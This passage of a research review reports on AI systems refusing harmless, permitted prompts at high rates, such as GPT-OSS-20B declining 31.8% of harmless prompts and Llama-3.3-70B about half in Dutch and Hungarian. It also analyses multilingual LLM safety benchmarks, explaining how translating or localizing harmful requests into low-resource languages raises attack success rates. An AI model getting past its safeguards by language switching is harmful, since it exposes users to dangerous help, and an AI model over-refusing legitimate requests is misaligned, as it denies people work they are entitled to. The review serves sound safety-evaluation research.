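The HarmBench part has roughly 174,000 generic harmful prompts, 9,463 localized ones and 33,280 harmless ones. A model judged 29,598 of the harmless prompts safe to answer in full, and only these count towards over-refusal. The localized set is small because the checker found suitable local terms for only 27% of the frames.

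Every version of a prompt gets the harm label of its English seed, but that label can misstate the version's danger. For example, a version that names a local extremist group may be more serious than the original. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum says the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another.

People with experience in AI safety or content moderation rated 440 of MSafeTemp's prompts, giving 600 judgements in 11 languages. On average, they scored the naturalness of the wording 4.43 out of 5 and the fit of the cultural details 4.46. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong, were unsure about 12% and skipped 3%. Some raters felt that a softened or fictional scenario still had a harmful purpose.

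The ratings provide little evidence about low-resource languages. The 11 languages rated were Bosnian, Bulgarian, Chinese, Croatian, English, French, German, Greek, Serbian, Swiss German and Ukrainian. Even among these, naturalness ranged from 4.99 in English to 3.38 in Greek. Each language had only one or two raters, so the exact scores are unreliable, but if the generator writes poorly in Greek, it may well do worse in Amharic or Yoruba. The raters also saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

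### Collecting answers

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. MSafeTemp removed this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token, and collected one answer per prompt. This makes results easier to repeat but misses harmful answers that the model gives only some of the time.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* instead collected ten answers to each MultiJail prompt from each of 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million in all. In low-resource languages, models more often refused a prompt on some tries and answered it on others. A single run is therefore least reliable in the languages where safety is most in doubt. The joint exercise also used one run per language, after repeated runs gave similar results in English and Japanese, but it did not check this in Swahili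 or Telugu.

The number of tries per request also affects what a score means. *How I Aligned Your Model* combined each of 200 requests with ten jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer on 19% of the attempts, but 60% of the requests got a harmful answer at least once in ten tries. The 60% is a worst-case figure, like the 79% for GPT-4.

### Judging them

Judges can read answers in the original language or translate them into English first. Translation lets one team judge answers in every language, as Yong and colleagues did with GPT-4's answers. But a translator may turn broken text into fluent English, making an answer look more useful than it is, or lose the detail that made an answer harmful. Native speakers avoid these problems but are expensive to hire for hundreds of thousands of answers, so most large tests use another language model as the judge.

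To compare the two approaches, the joint exercise had answers from two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, judged by both native speakers and a model. An answer was acceptable if it was both safe and relevant, and the human verdict counted when the judges disagreed. In every language, both open models' results were within about 10–15% of their English results. Vij and colleagues concluded that the model judge was promising as a baseline but still needed human oversight.

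The judge and the human experts differed most in Japanese and Telugu, according to Frontier Model Forum. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Politeness may be one reason. Vij and colleagues found that answers in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, and a judge that counts only an explicit "no" as a refusal could miss these. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A judge that relies on the opening would call these answers safe.

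People found some answers hard to classify too. Annotators occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and during the exercise the institutes added a "not applicable" category for edge cases.

Studies often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

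The model judge in the MultiJail study agreed well with two human evaluators, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83 overall, compared with an average of 0.96 in English. The human ratings are less reliable than they may seem, however, because both evaluators were among the paper's authors, native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the evaluators read most of the other languages through Google Translate. The sample also had only 30 answers per language.

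MSafeTemp's main judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, agreed less with other models. Two judges from another model family regraded about 2,500 answers to harmful prompts, and the table gives each one's kappa with the main judge.

| Second judge | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

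Agreement is weaker outside English for both judges. Kappa also depends on how common unsafe answers are, so some of the decline may be unrelated to language, and the figures can't show which judge was wrong. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. Llama-3.3-70B agreed on only 523 of the 1,134 answers that the main judge marked unsafe. The main judge counted partial help and information with both harmless and harmful uses as unsafe, but the others often accepted them.

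An ASR of 10% from MSafeTemp might therefore be nearer 5% with another judge. Comparisons between languages are more stable across judges. In three cases, the main judge's labels showed an untuned model failing more often on translated prompts than on English ones. Labels from Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern in all three cases, and labels from Llama Guard showed it in two. This check covered only Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, not the larger models in MSafeTemp's main results.

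Calibrating judges in English can also lead researchers to choose the wrong one. Lee and colleagues tested all 2,024 possible majority-vote panels of three drawn from 24 judge configurations. They compared each panel with human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. The best panel for English scored 0.882 on English answers but 0.754 on answers to localized Korean prompts. They chose a different panel that scored at least 0.783 on every version. The most accurate single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, covered only 77.4% of the material because it often refused to judge.

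### Turning judgements into scores

Tests that use the same kind of judgement can still report quite different numbers. Half of LinguaSafe's main measure, a "vulnerability score", comes from multiple-choice questions in which the model has to recognise harmful content, and half comes from the share of unsafe answers. Both halves also take severity into account, so a score of 30 doesn't mean an ASR of 30%. In the multiple-choice half, the most severe items have a weight of 1, the next two levels have weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and harmless borderline items have a weight of 0.

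MSafeTemp reports a plain ASR, shown below in percent for its HarmBench part. The "English template" column covers English prompts that went through the same slot-filling process as the prompts in other languages.

| Model | English original | English template | Translated | Localized | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
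| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

Olmo's ASR rises from 0% on the English originals to 13.7% in translation, so an English-only test would have missed its weakness. Llama's ASR falls from 13.0% to 5.3%. The fairer comparison starts from its 8.0% on the English templates, which makes the drop 2.7 points instead of 7.7. The 13.0% also comes from only 200 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5% to 18.0%.

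The choice of seeds can even reverse whether a model looks safer in English or in translation. MSafeTemp's second test set uses 500 WildGuardMix prompts in 44 languages, and nearly all the prompts are disguised requests. Gemma's ASR was higher in English than in translation on HarmBench (6.5% against 4.2%), but lower in English on WildGuardMix (0.8% against 3.2%). Olmo was much worse outside English on both.

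Localized prompts had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than translated ones for most models, but they exist for only about a quarter of the frames, so the two rates cover different mixes of requests. The difference therefore doesn't show that local details make a request safer. In a comparison of the same requests in twelve languages, with the wording otherwise fixed, Olmo's ASR was 14.0% with generic terms and 13.3% with local ones. Apertus-8B's was 11.2% with generic terms and 13.1% with local ones.

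Fewer than half of the requests that got through did so in both the localized and translated versions. *How I Aligned Your Model* takes this as evidence that localization exposes failures that translation misses. However, results might differ almost as much between two sets of generic terms, because a model often answers a frame with one set of terms and refuses it with another.

### What ASR leaves out

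A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR alone doesn't measure whether a model also refuses harmless prompts. On translated prompts, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both have an ASR of 0.4%, but GPT-OSS refuses 31.8% of the matched harmless prompts and Qwen refuses only 3.5%.

The raters called 19% of the harmless labels wrong. If a prompt labelled harmless is really harmful, GPT-OSS was right to refuse it and Qwen was wrong to answer it, so the true difference between the two models is probably smaller than 28 points. But mislabelling at that rate is unlikely to explain all of GPT-OSS's refusals.

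Over-refusal also varies by language, sometimes enough to account for a good safety score. On the localized WildGuardMix prompts, Llama-3.3-70B had its lowest ASR, 0.7%, in Dutch and Hungarian. It also refused harmless prompts most often in these two languages, at 50.2% and 46.8%, compared with 1.3% in English. Yoruba showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 9.8% and 0.5% of harmless prompts refused. Ranking languages by ASR alone would put Dutch and Hungarian first and hide the over-refusal in both.

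The same problem appears in other tests. On LinguaSafe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored as less vulnerable in Thai (5.9) and Arabic (7.0) than in English (14.0), but it was also highly oversensitive in Thai and Arabic. In Lee and colleagues' study, some models refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English, so part of their apparent safety in Korean was general caution. But most models' answers in Korean were also less harmful when they did not refuse, so caution was not the only cause.

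A test can also measure language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the prompt. In the joint exercise, models mixed languages in their answers to prompts in every language except English and French. Malay and Cantonese answers drifted into similar languages, and Farsi, Telugu and Swahili answers contained more invented or garbled text. A refusal in English may prevent harm, but it doesn't help a Telugu speaker who can't read English, and a harmful answer in English may be of little use to that person. Two models with an ASR of 5% in Telugu can therefore differ greatly in how helpful or harmful they are to Telugu speakers if one replies in Telugu and the other mostly in English. MSafeTemp's main results include over-refusal but not language consistency.

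## Does a failure in another language show that safety training did not transfer?

A failure in another language does not by itself show that safety training did not transfer. A harmful answer in Zulu may mean that refusals learned in English don't extend to Zulu, but the translation may also have garbled the request, or the model may give the same harmful answer in English. Similarly, a low failure rate may only mean that the model rarely understood the question. A single attack success rate (ASR) does not distinguish between these explanations.

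### Zulu and Hmong recalculated

In the 2023 tests of GPT-4, Hmong looked safer than Zulu by ASR but less safe once the unclear answers were left out. Shen and colleagues pair the harmful rate, the harmful share of relevant answers, with a second measure:

$$\text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Multiplying the two rates gives the ASR. Yong and colleagues did not report the two rates, so the table calculates them from the label shares they published. The last column shows what the ASR would have been if every unclear answer had been harmful.

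| Language | ASR | Following rate | Harmful rate | Highest possible ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 70.2% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 88.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 33.5% | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 34.2% | 46.6% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 gave a clear answer to 174 of the 520 Hmong prompts, and 150 of those answers were harmful. It gave clear answers in Guarani at almost the same rate, but its harmful rate was about half as high, so how well GPT-4 understands the prompts can't be the only difference between the two languages.

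The harmful rate also has a weakness, because it covers only the prompts that got a relevant answer. Those may have been the shortest or the best translated, and GPT-4 might have refused more of the others if it had understood them. If it had understood every Hmong prompt, its ASR could have been anywhere from 29% to 95%. The range for Zulu is 53% to 83%, entirely within the Hmong range, so we can't tell from these data which language was less safe.

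GPT-4 sometimes understood at least part of a prompt even when its answer was classed as "unclear". Some unclear answers were repetitive nonsense, and some misread a word, for example taking a computer script for a theatre script. But others explained a sensitive term without giving any usable help, or only translated the prompt into English, which took some understanding of it. Yong and colleagues did not analyse how much bad translations and GPT-4's weakness in the languages each contributed to the unclear answers.

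### When a low failure rate means incomprehension

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, published in October 2026, measured comprehension separately from harmfulness. The researchers wrote or adapted 400 harmful English prompts for a Nigerian setting and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt. The results below come from a sample of about 120 answers per model and language, with gaps in percentage points relative to English.

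| Model | English ASR | Yoruba gap | Yoruba understood | Pidgin gap | Pidgin understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | −35 | 28% | −12 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | −23 | 8% | +12 | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | −12 | 8% | +15 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | −7 | 92% | −1 | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | +15 | 31% | +15 | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | +23 | 72% | +5 | 55% |

Four models scored as safer in Yoruba than in English (a negative gap), but three of them understood at most 28% of the Yoruba prompts and refused almost none. Llama 3.1 8B often just repeated the prompt, and Aya 101 produced unrelated stock phrases.

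Pidgin is a useful check because the models understand the same requests better in it than in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B understands 8% of the prompts in Yoruba and 50% in Pidgin, and its gap changes from −23 points to +12. Qwen3 32B's gap changes from −12 to +15. This would be expected if incomprehension had been hiding weak safety behavior, but Yoruba and Pidgin also differ in other ways. For example, a native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts from scratch, while a linguist corrected machine translations for the Yoruba ones.

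GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case of a real safety failure in Yoruba. It understood most of the prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash still refused 55% of the Yoruba prompts.

But the comprehension scores are not fully reliable. GPT-4o Mini was scored as understanding only 50% of the English prompts, a lower share than in Yoruba. It also refused 47% of the English prompts, and perhaps the annotators saw no sign of understanding in a bare refusal. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but was scored as understanding only 8%, so it gave at least some of those answers without understanding the prompt. A garbled reply to a prompt about an ethnic group may still contain a slur. Incomprehension lowers the ASR but doesn't guarantee a harmless answer.

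Other tests address this problem by counting irrelevant answers separately. *XL-SafetyBench* reports a "neutral-safe rate", the share of replies that are harmless only because they are irrelevant or incoherent. Among 27 models built for particular countries or languages, this rate had a correlation of −0.81 with ASR. Some negative correlation is expected, since harmful answers, irrelevant answers and proper refusals must add up to 100%. But a correlation this strong also suggests that the low ASRs among these models came more from irrelevant replies than from refusals.

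*TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, includes harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Models gave more off-target answers to the harmless prompts in African languages than in English, and safety training can't explain that, because there was nothing to refuse. On the harmful prompts, the expected pattern of more failures in lower-resource languages was clear only when the researchers counted off-target answers together with harmful answers. That combined count is a fair measure of how badly a model serves speakers of a language, but a poor measure of transfer, because an off-target answer doesn't show whether the model would have refused.

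*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) goes further by classifying the harmless answers. In its tests, a user makes a harmful request and supplies a link to a web page that would help with it. The model first decides whether to fetch the page and then writes an answer. An automated audit sorted the harmless answers into genuine refusals, answers that declined because of the language, and answers that failed at the task. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" could miscount an answer of the second kind, like "I can't help with that in Igbo", as a genuine refusal, even though the model has not objected to the harm.

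When the request was in another language, genuine refusals made up 66–92% of the harmless answers from four commercial models, depending on the language. Small open models often failed at the task instead of refusing. No human checked the audit's categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### A statistical model of failure

Checking comprehension does not separate the other possible causes of a failure. Researchers at Stanford tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), using item response theory, a method from educational testing. A low exam score could mean a weak student or a hard exam. But if many students answer many of the same questions, a statistical model can estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a correct answer is a safe one.

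The study's 1.9 million responses to MultiJail, in ten languages, come from 61 "model configurations". These are 16 commercial models, most of them run at four settings that control how random the answers are. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

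where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- $\theta_j$: how safe the model is in general
- $\delta_{jL}$: how much safer or less safe that particular model is in language $L$
- $\beta_i$: how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- $\gamma_L$: how much harder language $L$ is for all models and prompts
- $\tau_{iL}$: how much harder this prompt is in language $L$ than the other terms predict
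- $\alpha_i$: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. The paper calls $\tau$ the "cross-lingual safety gap", a term that usually means the difference in failure rates. But $\tau$ is much narrower and covers only what is specific to one prompt in one language.

As an invented example, suppose a model has $\theta = 1$ and a prompt has $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$. In English, the chance of a safe response is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. In Swahili, the model is slightly weaker ($\delta = -0.2$) and the language slightly harder ($\gamma = 0.3$), so the chance falls to $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If a mistranslation also makes this one prompt much harder ($\tau = 1$), the chance falls to $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. The failure rate has then risen by 61 points, from 12% to 73%, but only 15 of those points come from the weaker model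 and harder language. The other 46 come from the mistranslation.

The pattern of failures helps distinguish the terms. If nearly all models do worse in Swahili on most prompts, $\gamma$ rises. If only one model does worse, its $\delta$ falls, and if many models do worse on one prompt in Swahili, that prompt's $\tau$ rises. Some ambiguity remains, because raising $\gamma$ for Swahili has the same effect as raising $\tau$ for every Swahili prompt. The Stanford researchers therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their $\tau$ values close to zero. They also set up the estimation to keep most other $\tau$ values small unless the data clearly support larger ones.

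The $\tau$ values depend partly on these choices. When the researchers used another language instead of English as the reference, on average only about 55 of the 100 largest values stayed in the top 100. That overlap is far more than chance would give, but too small to support confident claims about any single prompt.

More fundamentally, the terms describe where failures occur but don't explain them. $\gamma$ would rise if English safety training failed to transfer to Swahili in every model, but also if every model understood Swahili poorly and gave harmful answers as a result. A rise in $\gamma$ could therefore have either cause, even though the paper calls it "global language processing difficulty".

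Still, with all the data for one language hidden, the statistical model's predictions for that language distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones with a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those predictions were based only on each language model's general safety and each prompt's difficulty. So to a large extent the same models fail on the same prompts whatever the language. GPT-4's failures in Zulu and Hmong in 2023 overlapped much less, perhaps because it could not reliably interpret many of those prompts.

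### Bad translations, doubtful prompts and local meaning

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but most of the translations were good. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 prompt pairs and found notable problems in 11%, including 4% that were poor or unintelligible. Translation problems could therefore greatly distort the results for the few prompts they affect and still explain little of the overall variation.

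Mistranslation did matter for those few prompts. In Bengali, a question about selling illegal drugs became one about medicine, and models gave more unsafe responses than the other terms predicted. The average $\tau$ was 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well-translated ones. A translation that softens a question can raise the failure rate because the model no longer detects the danger, or because the judge penalises an answer to a question that is now harmless.

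A garbled translation can lower the measured failure rate, because the model can't give harmful help with a request it can't understand. Marx and Dunaiski measured failure rates more than a quarter higher in isiXhosa and isiZulu with human translators than with machine translation, although the rate also rose in English, where there was nothing to translate. Studies that rely on machine translation may therefore understate the danger in the languages that machines translate worst.

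Bad translation doesn't fully explain these failures, however. Nawal and colleagues found that models fetched the web page for a harmful request 27.5 percentage points more often when the request was in Igbo than when it was in English. Among the requests that automated judges considered faithful translations, the difference was still 23.3 points.

Some prompts are not clearly harmful even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. A model that refuses this question in Swahili is over-refusing, but the benchmark counts the refusal as safe. Comparing the same prompts across languages removes some of this error, but only if the model treats these prompts the same way in every language.

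A correct translation can also change how threatening a request seems. The Stanford researchers had native speakers examine 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme $\tau$ values. In 12, they saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers in Bengali. Five of the 12 also seemed less threatening, less specific, or different in formality in the new language. Cultural mismatch is therefore a plausible cause of some failures, but this sample can't be used to estimate how common it is because it had only 30 prompts, all selected for their extreme values.

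Conversely, translated tests miss harms that exist only locally. Fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that tenants in South Korea often pay, is a serious problem there. *XL-SafetyBench* includes requests for help with such fraud, which no translation of a generic English prompt would produce. If a model helps, it may not have recognised the fraud, or it may have recognised it and helped anyway, and only the second would be a failure of refusal. The test also checks whether models notice local taboos hidden in ordinary requests, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, as a thank-you present. Models that resisted jailbreaks well did not always notice these taboos. A model could hardly learn such local knowledge from English safety labels, so lacking it is weak evidence about whether refusal transfers.

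### Does English really come out worst?

In the Stanford study, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, and this does not seem to be because they failed to understand prompts in the other languages. Sixteen of the 22 are versions of xAI's Grok, so the researchers audited Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. An automated classifier flagged only 2.2% of these answers (about 4% in Javanese) as failing to understand the prompt. Removing them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained at least 6 points worse than each of the three languages. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the configurations that were least safe in English. The models typically gave detailed harmful help in English and a brief refusal in the lower-resource language.

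However, the classifier counted an answer as genuine if the model engaged with the content at all, so a fluent answer to a misread question could pass. The 2.2% is therefore better read as a minimum rate of incomprehension.

The result is also concentrated in a few models. It includes the 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic's Claude. Versions of one model that differ only in randomness behave very similarly, so counting separate models is more informative, and six of the 16 show the result. If language made no difference, each of the ten languages would be worst about a tenth of the time, so English would be worst for one or two models.

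The size of the difference varies too:

| Models | English failure rate | Bengali failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, without step-by-step reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Grok, with step-by-step reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time across all languages, so the differences in its reversal must be much smaller than those in the first row. Grok makes up over a quarter of the configurations, which helps explain why English was the least safe language in the pooled data.

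The reversal appeared again when the researchers repeated the study with XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. This makes a quirk of MultiJail a less likely explanation. But the group had changed, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones, so whether a given model does worst in English can depend on the prompts.

In *AIR-BENCH Live*, two DeepSeek models scored slightly safer across four languages than in English, which is consistent with the reversal. The newer Grok 4.3 scored the same on both.

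None of this contradicts the 2023 findings for the models they covered, ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT models in the Stanford study still often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. Prompt-specific difficulty was also most common in those two languages. Excluding the 40 reference prompts, it affected 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. But the study does overturn the general rule that English is always the safest language and that risk rises steadily as a language's resources fall.

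Swahili and Javanese are the lowest-resource languages in the Stanford study, and models now understand both fairly well. Only 0.7% of the study's responses were invalid or missing, whereas GPT-4 gave unclear answers to about two-thirds of the Hmong and Guarani prompts in 2023. The study therefore can't show what happens in languages such as Hmong, Igbo or Yoruba. It also left out open models because of cost.

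Much of the older pattern still appears in tests of open models or lower-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They rarely refused harmless prompts in either group, so the high-resource figure does not come from indiscriminate refusal. But the models may have failed to refuse some harmful prompts in low-resource languages because they misunderstood them.

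Commercial models had similar problems in the web-page tests, which covered Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole as well as Swahili, Chinese and Hindi. On average, the four commercial models fetched a page and gave a harmful answer for 17.7% of requests in English and 28.2–55.3% in the other languages. These rates are high partly because every page contained directly helpful material, so they can't be compared with rates for plain prompts.

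Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four, appears less safe in English than in Lao when the harmful-answer rate counts only requests for which it fetched the page, but safer in English when the rate counts all requests. Once it had fetched the page, it gave a harmful answer 73.5% of the time in English and 48.5% of the time in Lao. But it fetched the page for only 39.5% of the English requests, compared with all of the Lao ones, so roughly 29% of all English requests led to a harmful answer, compared with 49% of the Lao requests.

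### The missing baseline

Even a perfectly measured failure in another language can't show whether safety training transferred unless the model was also tested before that training. Shen and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 in five low-resource languages, both before and after its chat and safety training. The first two rows below are their averages. The last two come from multiplying those averages, so they are approximate.

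| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| Harmful rate | 80.4% | 57.0% |
| Harmful answers, as a share of all prompts | 20% | 21% |
| Refusals, as a share of all prompts | 5% | 16% |

Refusals in these languages roughly tripled after the training. The ASR in the third row stayed flat because the model also gave fewer irrelevant answers, and some of the new relevant ones were harmful. The finished model can therefore fail 21% of the time even if the training had a substantial effect. It is unclear whether that effect is transfer from English, because Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data contained.

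## What happens when a model is trained on English safety labels alone?

English-only training can change a model's behavior in other languages a great deal or hardly at all. In one set of experiments, training on English examples made toxic text much rarer in 17 languages. In another, it halved the rate of harmful answers in English but lowered it by only 4 percentage points in four other high-resource languages and by less than 1 point in five low-resource ones. In both cases the researchers chose the labels and tested the models before and after training, so the results measure transfer and not just the cross-lingual safety gap.

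### How DPO uses a pair of answers

The toxicity experiments used DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* defines it by a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_w - \log r_l)\big)\Big], \qquad r_w = \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}, \quad r_l = \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}$$

- $y_w$ and $y_l$: the answer marked better and the answer marked worse
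- $p(y)$: the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to the prompt
- $p_0(y)$: the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training
- $\beta$: a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy
- $\sigma$: the logistic function
- $\mathbb{E}$: the average over all the pairs in the training data

Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.5 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.69$. Applying $\sigma$ gives 2/3, so the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each training step. In this example, the pair's weight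 drops from 1/2 to 1/3 as the model learns it.

If every training pair is in English, the loss includes only the probabilities of English text. Any change in the model's Korean responses, for example, happens because the same parameters produce both languages.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six models. Each of their 24,576 training pairs had an English prompt, a toxic continuation and a non-toxic continuation marked as better. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that tend to draw out toxic text. Professionals had translated some of these prompts from English, and others targeted toxicity specific to one culture.

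For each prompt, a model wrote 25 short continuations, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each from 0 to 1. The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counted as toxic.

| Model | Parameters | Weights trained | Prompts with a toxic continuation, before | After | Average toxicity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
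| BLOOM | 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM | 7.1B | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Aya-23 | 8B | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

The drops are smaller in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In those models, Li and colleagues trained only adapters, small sets of added weights that came to less than 2% of the total. They think this is very likely why the drops are smaller. Since model size and training method changed together, the table doesn't show whether larger models transfer less.

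As a side effect, the training made continuations less predictable to a separate language model, which usually means less fluent, and made the larger models' wording more repetitive. But the larger BLOOM model scored almost the same as before on three general tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, so it had not simply become worse at those languages.

### Toxic neurons that languages share

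To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT, which has 196,608 neurons of the kind they studied. Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the text so far and, when active, makes certain next tokens more likely.

Researchers trained a simple classifier on English comments to tell toxic from non-toxic text using mGPT's internal activity. They picked the 100 neurons whose output best matched the pattern the classifier learned for toxic text, and found that 36 of them were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Although the search used only English, some of these neurons raised the probability of words with related meanings in several languages. One made sexual words more likely in English, Spanish and Russian.

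Suppressing the 36 neurons without any training lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. (The starting value differs from the table because this test always took the most probable next token.) After DPO, the same neurons were less active in all the languages. So the English pairs apparently taught mGPT to activate these neurons less, and Spanish toxicity fell because it depended on them too.

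This is good evidence that shared neurons can carry the effect, but weaker evidence that they carry all of it, because a search based on English would miss any neuron that produces toxic text only in Korean. The detailed experiments also covered only mGPT, the smallest of the models.

If transfer depends on shared representations, it should be strongest in languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues tested this with bilingual sentence retrieval. Using 200 prompts available in every language, they measured how often mGPT's internal representation of a prompt in another language, such as Hindi, was closest to that of the matching English prompt. Retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity (measured on each prompt's most toxic continuation). Romance and Germanic languages had the highest accuracy and the largest drops, while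 Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest.

With only about 17 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.4 to 0.9. The four languages with the smallest drops also had the least pre-training text in mGPT, so the amount of text might explain both results. Retrieval would still be a useful warning sign, because a developer can measure it without safety labels in the language.

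The study included no low-resource languages because the toxicity scorer doesn't support them. It also measured toxicity rather than refusal, and a model can do well on one but not the other. As with a low ASR, a good toxicity score may only mean that the model produced nonsense.

### English labels and harmful requests

Shen and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 to decline harmful requests. They used HH-RLHF, an English dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. In the main experiments, they machine-translated it into all ten test languages, so the model was trained in every test language on judgements that came from English data.

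Supervised fine-tuning on these translations lowered the harmful rate (the share of relevant answers that were harmful) from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages and from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it less, to 66.0% and 78.0% respectively. The paper reports larger reductions for high-resource languages than these rates imply. For example, it reports a 23.0-point reduction for fine-tuning, but the difference between the rates is 20.0 points.

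An appendix has the results of training on the English data alone. The table below separates English from the other high-resource languages and shows averages recalculated from each language's rates.

| Training | English | Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning, English only | 43% | 71.3% | 79.6% |
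| Reinforcement learning, English only | 60% | 70.3% | 79.2% |
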